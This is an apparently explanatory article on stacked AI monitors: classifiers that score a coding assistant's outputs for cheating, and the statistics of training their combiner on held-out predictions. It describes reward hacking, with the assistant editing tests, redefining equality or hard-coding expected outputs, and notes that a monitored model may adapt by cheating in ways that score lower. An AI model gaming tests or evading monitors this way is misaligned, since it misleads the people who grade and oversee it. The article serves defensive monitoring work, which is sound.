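# Training AI monitors on held-out predictions, and what happens when the monitored system adapts

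## What is a stacked monitor?

A monitor is a classifier that scores the outputs of an AI system, called the monitored system, for some fault, such as harmful content, deception or plain error. It flags every output that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers rely on monitors because language models produce far more text and code than people have time to read. A flag can block an answer, send it to a human reviewer, or lower the reward that the monitored system receives in training.

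In a stacked monitor, several base models each score the output, and a second-level model, the combiner, turns those scores into one final score. The design comes from stacking, a statistical technique that David Wolpert introduced in 1992 for combining the predictions of several models. The term "stacked monitor" refers to a combination of methods from the statistics of stacking and from recent work on AI monitors, not to a single published method.

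### A coding assistant that cheats on tests

Suppose a language model works as a coding assistant. It receives a programming task and a file of tests, writes a solution, runs the tests and revises its code. An automated grader counts the task as done when the tests pass. The assistant can pass them by writing correct code or by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sorts the observed cheating into four strategies: editing the tests, redefining the comparison operator so that unequal values count as equal, counting calls so as to return different answers to the same input, and returning the expected result when the input exactly matches a test.

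How people count cheating attempts can change their conclusions about a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust.

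A monitor for the coding assistant needs labelled examples, with label 1 for a cheating answer and 0 for an acceptable one. What counts as a 1 is a choice. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and labelled them in two ways. Let $A$ be the event that the final files show tampered tests, hard-coded outputs or a similar shortcut, and $G$ the event that the attempt passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. The two labels are

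$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G].$$

For a coding assistant, labeling every attempt to cheat is more useful than labeling only those that succeed. If an assistant deletes one failing test but still fails another, the attempt label is 1 and the success label is 0. On problems where the assistant could edit the tests, some monitors trained on the success label did worse than chance at identifying attempts. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, also reports cheating in runs that failed even the visible tests.

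Labels also contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to judge most of the attempts, and a second model agreed with it on 95.9% of those it rechecked. When judges disagree on about 4% of answers, a gap of one percentage point between two monitors may come from labeling errors. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by writing tests that contradict the task description, so any answer that passes them must have violated that description.

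### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The monitor gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of bad answers that it fails to flag. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 answers from the coding assistant, of which 100 cheat and 900 are honest.

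| Threshold | Cheating answers flagged | Cheating answers missed | Honest answers flagged | Honest answers passed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 40% | 1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The chance that a flagged answer is a cheat depends on both error rates and on how common cheating is. At the threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags 125 answers, and 80 of them (64%) are cheats. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were cheats, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and flag about 50 honest answers, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

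For this reason, developers of monitors for large services aim for very low false-positive rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of one of their classifiers for harmful exchanges so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes the share of all conversations flagged, which is close to the false-positive rate as long as nearly all the conversations are harmless. A false-positive rate also depends on which acceptable outputs it is measured on. An honest attempt that fails may look more like cheating than an honest success does, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports false alarms on the two separately.

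A common measure that needs no threshold is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of bad outputs caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counted as half:

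$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\phi(s_i - s_j), \qquad \phi(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d>0\\ \tfrac12 & d=0\\ 0 & d<0\end{cases}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and acceptable outputs. Suppose three cheating answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The cheating answer has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

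AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks examples, so two monitors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently in use. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both reached an AUROC of 0.960, but at a threshold of 0.5 Gemini's false-positive rate was 2.2% and Grok's, measured on a somewhat smaller set, was 9.4%. Pooling different tasks can also inflate AUROC, because a monitor can raise its score by separating obvious cheats on one task from obviously honest work on another. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed the AUROC within each programming problem and averaged the results.

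Some researchers measure only the part of the curve that matters in practice. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under it for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) fixes the number of false alarms and compares the share of harmful prompts caught.

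### Where the scores come from

Most monitors are one of three kinds. One kind is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that receives a transcript of the assistant's work and an instruction to judge it. Quan and colleagues, for example, asked the model for some reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100, which they divided by 100 to get a score. This method needs no labelled training examples, but it requires running another language model on every output.

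A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers train further on labelled examples of the fault. In their study of cost-effective classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and trained models to respond to a fixed question with "harmful" or "not". Their classifiers scored prompts, but the same procedure works for answers.

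A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes as input the monitored system's activations, the numbers the system computes internally as it works. A linear probe scores a vector of activations $h$ as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the system already computes the activations, a probe adds very little computation and can score an answer before the system has finished writing it.

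### From several scores to one verdict

Suppose the coding assistant has one monitor of each kind. For every answer they produce three scores $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the combiner is a function of these. A simple choice is logistic regression:

$$s = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3).$$

Training on labelled answers sets the weights. Suppose it gives $w_0=-3$, $w_1=2$ for the prompted model, $w_2=1$ for the fine-tuned classifier and $w_3=4$ for the probe. An answer with scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.80, in that order, then gets a final score of 0.83, and an answer with scores of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 gets 0.59. With a threshold of 0.7, the stacked monitor flags only the first. A plain average would give both answers 0.55. The combiner separates them because, in this invented case, the probe was the best guide to the labels in the training data.

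Several similar designs lack this trained second level. Jiang and colleagues put four component scores on a common scale and add them with equal weights, so they don't need to train a combiner. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all outputs and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews several such systems, including some with a probe as the first stage. The second classifier normally judges the output without using the first one's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest improving cascades by feeding that score into the second stage, which would make them close to stacked monitors.

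The word "stacking" also has a looser meaning in AI safety. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) use it for safeguards placed in layers around a model. If a flag from any layer blocks the answer, false alarms add up. Three layers that each independently flag 5% of honest answers together flag about 14%. Both point out that layers help only if they fail on different inputs. A combiner has the same limitation, since it can catch few of the cheats that all its base models miss.

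### Three uses of a second level

Combining several detectors is the most familiar use. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a monitor of this type for wrong answers to cybersecurity questions. Five base models each received a different block of information:

- which answer the language model gave
- surface features such as its length and format
- its text
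- signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

A sixth base model received the activations. The base models and the combiner were all logistic regressions. Li and colleagues trained the combiner once with the other five scores and once with all six. They used the difference in AUROC to measure how much the activations added beyond the other sources.

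A second-level model can also predict where one particular model will be wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied guardrails, filters that mark a text as safe or unsafe and often return nothing except that verdict. Given a text $x$ and the guardrail's verdict $\hat y$, their second model estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label $y$:

$$c(x,\hat y) = P(y = \hat y \mid x, \hat y).$$

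Each of its training examples consists of a text, the verdict, and whether the verdict was correct. Operators can set aside the verdicts it rates least likely to be correct. If there are only two possible verdicts and $c$ is the estimated probability that the verdict is correct, the probability that the text is bad is $c$ if the guardrail marked it unsafe and $1-c$ if it marked it safe. The study mainly concerns texts sent to AI systems, but the idea also applies to their outputs. For the coding assistant, such a model might learn that the probe's flags are usually wrong when the programmer had asked for changes to the tests.

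In the remaining use, a base model's score is one input feature among others. One variant tested by Faulkner and colleagues appends the guardrail's verdict to a list of 3,072 numbers that represent the text, and feeds the combined list to a small neural network. Outside AI monitoring, *TRACE* (2026) predicts route changes in internet traffic. Its second-level model receives the predictions of three base models, statistics on how much they disagree, some of the original measurements, and products of predictions with measurements. The products let the weight given to a base model depend on the measurements. A monitor for the coding assistant could likewise take the number of changed test lines as an input alongside the three scores.

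### In-sample and out-of-sample predictions

In all three uses, one model's predictions become training data for another. To train a combiner, a developer needs the base scores for many labelled answers and can get them in more than one way.

Suppose the developer trains the probe on 1,000 labelled answers and then runs it on the same 1,000. Each resulting score is an in-sample prediction, meaning a prediction on an example that the model was trained on. The probe has already been given the correct label for that answer, like a student who has studied the exam questions beforehand. An out-of-sample, or held-out, prediction is one on an example that had no influence on the model. Leaving an answer out of the training set isn't enough to meet this condition, because the answer also influences the probe if the developer uses it to decide which layer of activations the probe should read.

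Once the monitor is in use, the assistant's answers are new, so the combiner receives out-of-sample base scores. If the combiner was trained on in-sample scores, it learned from scores that are typically more accurate than the ones it now receives.

The term "stacking" is used for systems with either kind of score. The algorithm printed in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, fits every base model on the full training set and then runs them on that same set to produce the combiner's inputs. Li and colleagues instead train their combiner on cross-fitted scores, meaning that each base model scores only examples left out of its own training.

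### Two questions about the error rates

The reliability of a stacked monitor's stated error rates depends partly on whether its training signal is held out, meaning that each base score used to train the combiner came from a model that the scored example had not influenced.

The other is whether the error rates still hold once the monitored system reacts to the monitor. The 5% and 20% in the table apply to answers that the coding assistant gave at one point in time. Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor's score as a penalty while training the assistant further, which changes the assistant's answers. Any change in the monitored system's outputs that depends on the monitor or its verdicts is called adaptation. The assistant may cheat less, or it may cheat in ways that score lower, and either could explain a drop in flags. METR raises the same problem for future models, noting that far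 fewer visible faults could mean that a model has learned to evade detection. Held-out scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they measure how the monitor handles unfamiliar answers from the old assistant, and the new one may answer differently.

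## Why must the base predictions be held out?

A combiner trained on in-sample scores can give too much weight to base models that have memorised their training labels, because those models look more reliable than they are.

### Wolpert's two-level training set

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, called the original labelled examples the level 0 training set and the combiner's training data the level 1 training set. To build level 1, a developer removes one example $(x_i, y_i)$, trains every base model on the rest, and asks each one for a prediction at $x_i$. These predictions become the inputs of a new training example, which keeps the label $y_i$:

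$$\left(\hat p_1^{(-i)}(x_i),\ \dots,\ \hat p_K^{(-i)}(x_i)\,;\ y_i\right).$$

The superscript $(-i)$ marks a model trained without example $i$. Leaving out each of the $n$ examples in turn gives $n$ level 1 examples, which the combiner trains on. The base models then train again on the full level 0 set, and these final versions score new inputs.

Wolpert's illustration uses inputs of three numbers, with their sum as the label. One of the five examples is (0, 0, 0), with the label 0. Two base models train on the other four examples and then guess the label of (0, 0, 0). Their two guesses and the correct label, 0, form one level 1 example.

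The base models have not trained on the removed pair, so their predictions will generally differ from the correct answer, and the differences provide information about how the models err on new inputs. If the pair had stayed in the training set, a base model could have returned the stored label. Wolpert pointed out that a look-up table reproduces a noiseless training set perfectly, so good performance on that set doesn't show that a model can predict new cases.

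Several familiar methods are special cases of stacking. Picking the base model with the lowest cross-validation error uses a combiner that can only copy one of its inputs, and plain averaging uses one that ignores its training data. Wolpert expected more flexible combiners to do better, but he admitted that choosing the base models, the combiner and its inputs was still "black art". Sakkis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues described an early application to spam filtering in *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, and compared the combiner to a committee president who learns when to trust each member.

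### Breiman's weights

In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman turned Wolpert's scheme into a specific procedure for regression, where the label is a number. His combiner is a weighted sum of the base predictions $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_K$, with weights that minimise the squared error of the held-out predictions:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K \ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\hat\mu_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\right)^2.$$

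If the predictions in this formula are in-sample, the weights can become useless. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, study linear models in which each larger model contains all the variables of the smaller ones. Any weighted sum of these models is a function the largest model can represent, and the largest model, fitted by least squares, already has the lowest squared error on the training labels of any such function. Minimizing that error therefore gives the largest model a weight of 1 and the others 0, however poorly the largest model predicts new data.

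The degrees of freedom of a fitted model $\hat f$ measure how far its predictions follow the noise in its own training labels:

$$\text{df}(\hat f) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{cov}\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If someone drew fresh labels for the same inputs, the expected mean squared error would exceed the expected training error by $2\sigma^2\,\text{df}/n$. For a linear regression, df is simply the number of variables, so 30 variables and 100 examples give a gap of $0.6\sigma^2$. A held-out prediction has no covariance with the noise in its own example's label, which removes this source of optimism.

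Chen and colleagues also use the formula to build an alternative to held-out predictions, which keeps the in-sample predictions and adds a penalty for complexity. For nested linear models that differ by at least three dimensions, they prove that the stacked model has a lower expected error than the single model that a standard criterion selects. Their method assumes that the noise variance and each model's dimension are known, but developers know neither for a fine-tuned language model.

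Even with held-out predictions, Breiman's experiments had a problem with unstable weights. The base models all predict the same quantity, so their predictions are highly correlated, and unconstrained least squares can give them large weights of opposite sign. With weights of 5 and −4, for example, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 1.0, while scores of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.1. Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on non-negative weights, which seemed to perform best. He argued that non-negative weights summing to one keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest base predictions. He did not force the weights to sum to one, because this made little difference and their sum was close to one anyway.

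The constraint against negative weights matters less for classifiers. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) compares three versions of a linear combiner on classification tasks and finds almost identical error rates with and without the constraint. Negative weights did make the combiner harder to interpret, which may justify avoiding them when a reviewer needs to know which base model caused a flag.

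### A base model that memorises its training set

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled answers from the coding assistant, half of them cheating and half honest. Base model A has memorised these answers and their labels, so it is correct on all of them, but it is correct on only 60% of new answers. Base model B is correct on 80% of both. Suppose also that each model is equally accurate on cheating and honest answers, and that on new answers the two models err independently. The combiner's training data then look like this:

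| Base predictions | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |

With in-sample predictions, copying A gives the correct label every time. The combiner therefore learns to copy A and ignore B, and the developer records an error rate of zero. Once deployed, the stacked monitor has a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 40% each, whereas B alone would have had 20% for both.

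With held-out predictions, the two models disagree on 440 answers, and B is right on 320 of them. The combiner learns to follow B and scores 80% when deployed. If a flag counts as +1 and a pass as −1, the best weights for a logistic combiner are the log-odds that each base model is correct:

$$w_A = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41, \qquad w_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the same answers as B, but A's prediction still changes the probability. When both models flag an answer, the weights sum to 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 that the answer is a cheat. When only B flags it, the sum is 0.98 and the probability is 0.73. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can set the threshold at 0.8, so that the monitor flags an answer only when both models do. This catches 48% of cheating answers and flags 8% of honest ones.

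In-sample predictions would make A's weight $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite. In practice, the weight grows until a penalty or a limit on training stops it. Partial memorisation can cause the same failure. If A were correct on 90% of its training answers, its in-sample weight would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and the combiner would still follow A's prediction in every disagreement.

Some common classifiers work by storing their training examples. One base model in the spam filter scored an email by finding the most similar stored emails and weighting each one's label by the inverse cube of its distance. A stored email is at distance zero from itself, so its own label would outweigh all the others. Sakkis and colleagues avoided this by having the base models score only emails they had not been trained on.

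### Evidence from pre-validation

Medical statisticians met the same problem when combining thousands of gene measurements with a few clinical facts such as age and tumour size. In 2002 Robert Tibshirani and Bradley Efron proposed pre-validation. A first-stage model trained on other patients predicts each patient's outcome from the gene measurements, and a second-stage regression combines this held-out prediction with the clinical facts.

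*A study of pre-validation* (Höfling and Tibshirani, 2008) compares in-sample and held-out predictions using data from 78 breast cancer patients with measurements on 4,918 genes. When the first-stage model made its predictions in-sample, the second stage gave them a coefficient of 4.10. With held-out predictions, the coefficient fell to 1.54. For another first-stage model, the coefficient fell from 5.62, which had looked highly significant, to 0.72, which was not significant.

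In *Pre-validation Revisited*, Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) simulated outcomes from known linear models and compared each approach's mean squared error, as estimated from the training data, with its error on newly drawn data. In one simulation the outcome depended only on the first-stage variables, and in the other it also depended on external predictors, which correspond to the clinical facts.

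| Other predictors | First-stage predictions | Estimated error | Error on new data | Error on new data ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | In-sample | 15,752 | 28,196 | 1.79 |
| No | Held-out | 27,827 | 28,196 | 1.01 |
| Yes | In-sample | 5,979 | 37,300 | 6.24 |
| Yes | Held-out | 31,066 | 35,578 | 1.15 |

Without other predictors, the true error was 79% higher than the in-sample estimate and 1.3% higher than the pre-validated one. With other predictors, the true error was 14.5% higher than the pre-validated estimate. Shang and colleagues fitted the second stage and estimated its error on the same examples, so the error estimate was not held out even though the inputs were. The developer of a stacked monitor likewise needs separate labelled examples to measure the combiner's error rates.

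In the simulation with other predictors, the two procedures produced similarly good models, with errors on new data only about 5% apart. The in-sample predictions mostly damaged the estimate. They did far more damage to the model itself in a synthetic genetic study of 300 people and 5,000 genetic variants, where the second stage gave the genetic prediction a weight of 1.11 with in-sample predictions and 0.16 with held-out ones. On test data, the held-out version explained 70% of the variation in the outcome ($R^2$ = 0.70), while the in-sample version did worse than predicting the average for everyone ($R^2$ = −0.29). The difference was small on real data from 295 breast cancer patients, with test misclassification of 45.1% for in-sample predictions and 41.2% for held-out ones.

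### Why ordinary significance tests still fail

Even when every base score is held out, the obvious test of whether a probe adds anything to the other base models is unreliable. The test divides the probe's coefficient in the combiner by its standard error and compares the result, the $t$-statistic, with a normal distribution. A held-out score does not depend on its own example's label, but it does depend on the labels of other examples, so the scores and labels as a whole are not independent.

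An extreme case shows the dependence. Take 100 labelled answers, 50 of them cheating, and a base model that always predicts the share of cheats in its training data. It predicts 49/99, or about 0.495, when a cheating answer is left out, and 50/99, or about 0.505, when an honest one is. These held-out scores separate the two classes perfectly, but with the honest answers scored as more likely to be cheating. Because the model ignores the answers, a significance test on these scores would be meaningless.

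For a first-stage linear regression on $p$ variables that have no relation to the outcome, and with no other predictors, Höfling and Tibshirani derived the distribution that the $t$-statistic approaches as the sample grows:

$$t \to \frac{C - p}{\sqrt{C}}, \qquad C \sim \chi^2_p,$$

where $\chi^2_p$ is the distribution of a sum of $p$ squared standard normal variables. When $p$ is large, this has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. A two-sided test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time then does so about 17% of the time.

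Höfling and Tibshirani proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the data to break the link between the genes and the outcome, then compares the observed statistic with its values on the shuffled data. They repeated the breast cancer analysis with 100 random divisions of the data. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 66 of them, and three versions of the permutation test did so in 21, 27 and 62.

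Permutation can go wrong when the first-stage variables are correlated with the other predictors, as the scores of several monitors usually are. Shang and colleagues instead use a parametric bootstrap. They predict the outcome from the other predictors alone, add randomly drawn residuals to create artificial outcomes, and rerun both stages on each artificial dataset. Any apparent effect of the first-stage variables in these datasets is due to chance, so the reruns show how large the $t$-statistic can get by chance. In nine simulated settings, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 7%, against a target of 5%, and the test detected real effects at least 94% of the time.

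### What counts as "seen"?

Even when a developer leaves an example out of training, information about it or its label can leak into a base score through similar examples, a language model's pretraining, the labelling process, and the developer's own choices.

#### Near-duplicates and shared sources

The coding assistant may produce ten solutions to the same task that differ only in variable names. If nine are in the training data, a base model that has memorised them will probably score the tenth correctly. The combiner then receives a score that is technically held out but almost as accurate as an in-sample one, so it gives the memorising model too much weight.

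Examples from one source can also share patterns without being copies. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts. A logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets drawn from the same datasets as the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when the classifier was tested on a dataset entirely excluded from its training.

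A developer can run the same comparison on a monitor by holding out whole tasks, datasets or time periods and checking how far each base model's accuracy drops. A drop could be due to near-duplicates, but a new dataset may also be harder or contain different attacks. To help separate these explanations, the developer can find and remove pairs of very similar texts, then repeat the ordinary test.

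#### Pretraining data

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a model pretrained on web text. If that text includes the monitor's labelled examples, leaving an example out of fine-tuning does not make the prediction for it held out, because every version of the classifier starts from the same pretrained model, which was already trained on that example. A prompted language model has the same problem, even though the developer never trained it on the examples.

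*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly benchmarks can end up in training data. People copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and the copies are then included in later training runs. Even benchmarks with restricted access may enter indirectly, for example when one model trains on another's outputs. The paper cites an audit of the open model Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

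One check is Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. A text that a model has never processed is likely to contain a few words that the model considers very improbable. The test takes the $K$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set $E$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the test with $K$ at 5, 10 and 20 and finds a low probability that its fine-tuning examples were in the training data of a Llama 2 chat model. The result can mislead for code, because boilerplate is predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on that file. The test also can't show whether the training data included the label with the text.

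Comparing the base model's accuracy on published examples and on newly written ones of the same kind tests more directly whether it saw the labels in pretraining. A simple word-count classifier has had no pretraining, so running it on both sets shows whether the new examples are merely harder.

#### Labels written by a base model

Developers often use a language model to label their data, as Jiang and colleagues did for most of the attempts in HACKTRACE. Suppose the same model is also a base model, and its verdicts are correct 85% of the time. It appears correct almost every time when scored against its own labels, so the combiner learns to copy it. The developer then measures an error rate near zero when the true rate is 15%.

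Held-out data can't reveal this error if the base model labels that data too, because its predictions will match its own labels just as well on examples it wasn't trained on. Labels from a related language model that makes similar mistakes can cause a weaker version of the same problem.

To test for a leak, people can label a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and the developer can compute each base model's accuracy against both sets of labels. If the model that wrote the original labels is much less accurate against the human labels, and the other models don't show a similar drop, that suggests a leak. Tasks like those in ImpossibleBench offer another check, because a system that passes their contradictory tests must have cheated, so no judge is needed to label it.

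#### Prompts and settings tuned on the same examples

A developer who tries 50 prompts on 100 labelled answers and keeps the best one has fitted the prompt to those answers. Suppose every prompt is truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent. The best of the 50 will score about 80% on the 100 answers by luck. If the combiner trains on the same answers, it will give the prompted model a log-odds weight of about 1.39 instead of the correct 0.85. Choosing a probe's layer or a classifier's training settings on the same examples has the same effect.

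Selecting variables in gene studies carries the same risk. In the breast cancer analysis, the first-stage model used the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome. Höfling and Tibshirani selected these genes again each time they left out a group of patients, citing earlier work which showed that selecting variables once on all the data biases the results. The equivalent for a monitor is to repeat the search for a prompt or layer each time examples are held out, using only the remaining examples. If held-out accuracy is then noticeably lower than with a single search on all the data, the single search had leaked information about the held-out examples.

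As a further check, the developer can shuffle the labels among the answers at random and rerun the whole procedure, including the search for prompts and settings. Accuracy on held-out examples should then be no better than chance. If it is clearly higher, the procedure is using labels it shouldn't have. The check does not detect near-duplicates or contaminated pretraining data, because shuffling also breaks the link between an answer's label and the labels of its copies.

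## When does cross-validation give valid held-out predictions?

Wolpert's scheme leaves out one example at a time, so 1,000 labelled answers require 1,000 training runs for every base model. Developers usually use K-fold cross-validation, which leaves out larger groups called folds. The out-of-fold predictions are properly held out only if the other folds carry no information about the particular answers being scored. For neural base models, the pretraining data must not contain those answers either.

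### The K-fold procedure

Suppose a developer wants to train a stacked monitor with $J$ base models. ($K$ counted base models in Breiman's formula, but from here on it counts folds.) The steps are:

1. Set aside a calibration set, which will fix the threshold. Divide the remaining $n$ labelled answers into $K$ folds of equal size, with about the same share of cheating answers in each.
2. For each fold, train every base model on the other $K-1$ folds.
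3. Run these models on the fold that was missing from their training data. After $K$ rounds, every answer has one out-of-fold score from each base model.
4. Train the combiner on the out-of-fold scores and the labels.
5. Train every base model once more, this time on all $n$ answers.
6. Choose the threshold on the calibration set, then deploy the retrained base models with the combiner.

Write $k(i)$ for the fold that contains answer $i$, and $f_j^{(-k)}$ for base model $j$ trained without fold $k$. The combiner $g$ trains on the examples

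$$\left(f_1^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\ \dots,\ f_J^{(-k(i))}(x_i)\,;\ y_i\right), \qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

and the deployed monitor computes $s(x) = g\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_J(x)\big)$, where $f_j$ is the version trained on everything. With 1,000 answers and $K=5$, each fold model trains on 800 answers, the combiner trains on 1,000 sets of scores, and each base model needs six training runs.

### The retraining mismatch

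Step 5 replaces the base models after the combiner has learned their weights. With $K=5$, the combiner learns from the scores of models trained on 80% of the data but then receives scores from models trained on all of it.

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier is correct on 76% of new answers after training on 800 and on 80% after training on 1,000, while a probe is correct on 78% in both cases. If their errors are independent and equally common in both classes, the combiner gives the probe a log-odds weight of 1.27 and the classifier 1.15. The deployed monitor therefore follows the probe whenever the two disagree, and is correct 78% of the time. The correct weight for the retrained classifier is 1.39, which would have raised the monitor's accuracy to 80%.

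This error is usually much smaller than the one from in-sample scores, which can make a model with 60% accuracy look perfect. It also tends to be in the opposite direction, with cross-validation slightly understating how accurate a base model will be after retraining. A larger $K$ reduces the mismatch because each fold model trains on more of the data (90% with ten folds). To check whether the remaining mismatch matters, the developer can train each base model on 80%, 90% and 100% of the available answers and compare accuracy on a separate set of answers.

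Retraining can also change the scale of the scores, for example by making a classifier more confident. Choosing the threshold after retraining accounts for this change but doesn't update the combiner's weights.

### Holdout stacking and the spam filter

Holdout stacking avoids the mismatch by skipping the retraining. The developer trains the base models once on part of the data, trains the combiner on their scores for the rest, and deploys those same base models. However, both levels learn from fewer examples.

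In 2001, Sakkis and colleagues tried both designs on 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam and the rest from a linguistics mailing list. One base model estimated the probability of spam from the words in the message, and the other compared the message with stored emails. The combiner also compared its input, which was the message's words and the two base scores, with stored examples.

They divided the emails into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, splitting the other nine into three folds. In the K-fold version, they trained one combiner on the out-of-fold scores from all three folds, then retrained the base models on all nine parts. In the holdout version, they trained a separate combiner on each fold and kept the base models trained on the other two folds. They then averaged the results for the three combiners.

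The measure of success, the total cost ratio, compares the cost of having no filter with the cost of the filter's mistakes:

$$\text{TCR} = \frac{N_{\text{spam}}}{\lambda\, N_{\text{legitimate blocked}} + N_{\text{spam passed}}},$$

where $\lambda$ states how many passed spam messages are as bad as one blocked legitimate message. Higher values are better, and a value below 1 means that users would be better off without the filter.

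| Filter | TCR, $\lambda=1$ | Cost of mistakes | TCR, $\lambda=9$ | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single base model | 7.18 | 67 | 3.82 | 126 |
| Holdout stacking | 8.44 | 57 | 3.98 | 121 |
| K-fold stacking | 8.60 | 56 | 4.08 | 118 |

Each value in the cost columns is 481 divided by the ratio. At $\lambda=1$, the two stacked filters differ by only about one mistake in total across 2,893 emails, but the mix of mistakes differs. Their reported precision and recall imply that the K-fold filter passed about 50 spam messages and blocked 6 legitimate ones, while the holdout filter passed about 40 and blocked 16.

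These ratios are probably optimistic, because Sakkis and colleagues tried 140 combiner settings for each design and cost level and used the same test emails both to pick the best setting and to report its performance. Most of the other settings also beat the best single base model, but combiners that used only the one or two most similar emails often did worse than the base models.

Sakkis and colleagues expected K-fold stacking to do better because its final base models train on more data. They also pointed out that its combiner might learn to give the wrong models too much weight, because it learns from base models trained on two thirds of the data but is then used with base models trained on all of it. The results suggest that the extra data at least made up for this mismatch. When labels are plentiful or base models take a lot of compute to train, holdout stacking loses little performance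 and needs only one training run per base model.

### Cheaper held-out scores

Some base models provide held-out scores without any extra training. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the $n$ available. The probability that a tree never draws a given example is

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 will therefore not have trained on a particular answer. Their average score for that answer is called an out-of-bag prediction, and it can serve as the forest's input to the combiner. The deployed forest averages all 500 trees, so its scores vary somewhat less than the ones the combiner learned from. Out-of-bag predictions can also make a forest look worse than it is, as Silke Janitza and Roman Hornung found in small samples with equal class sizes and many weak predictors.

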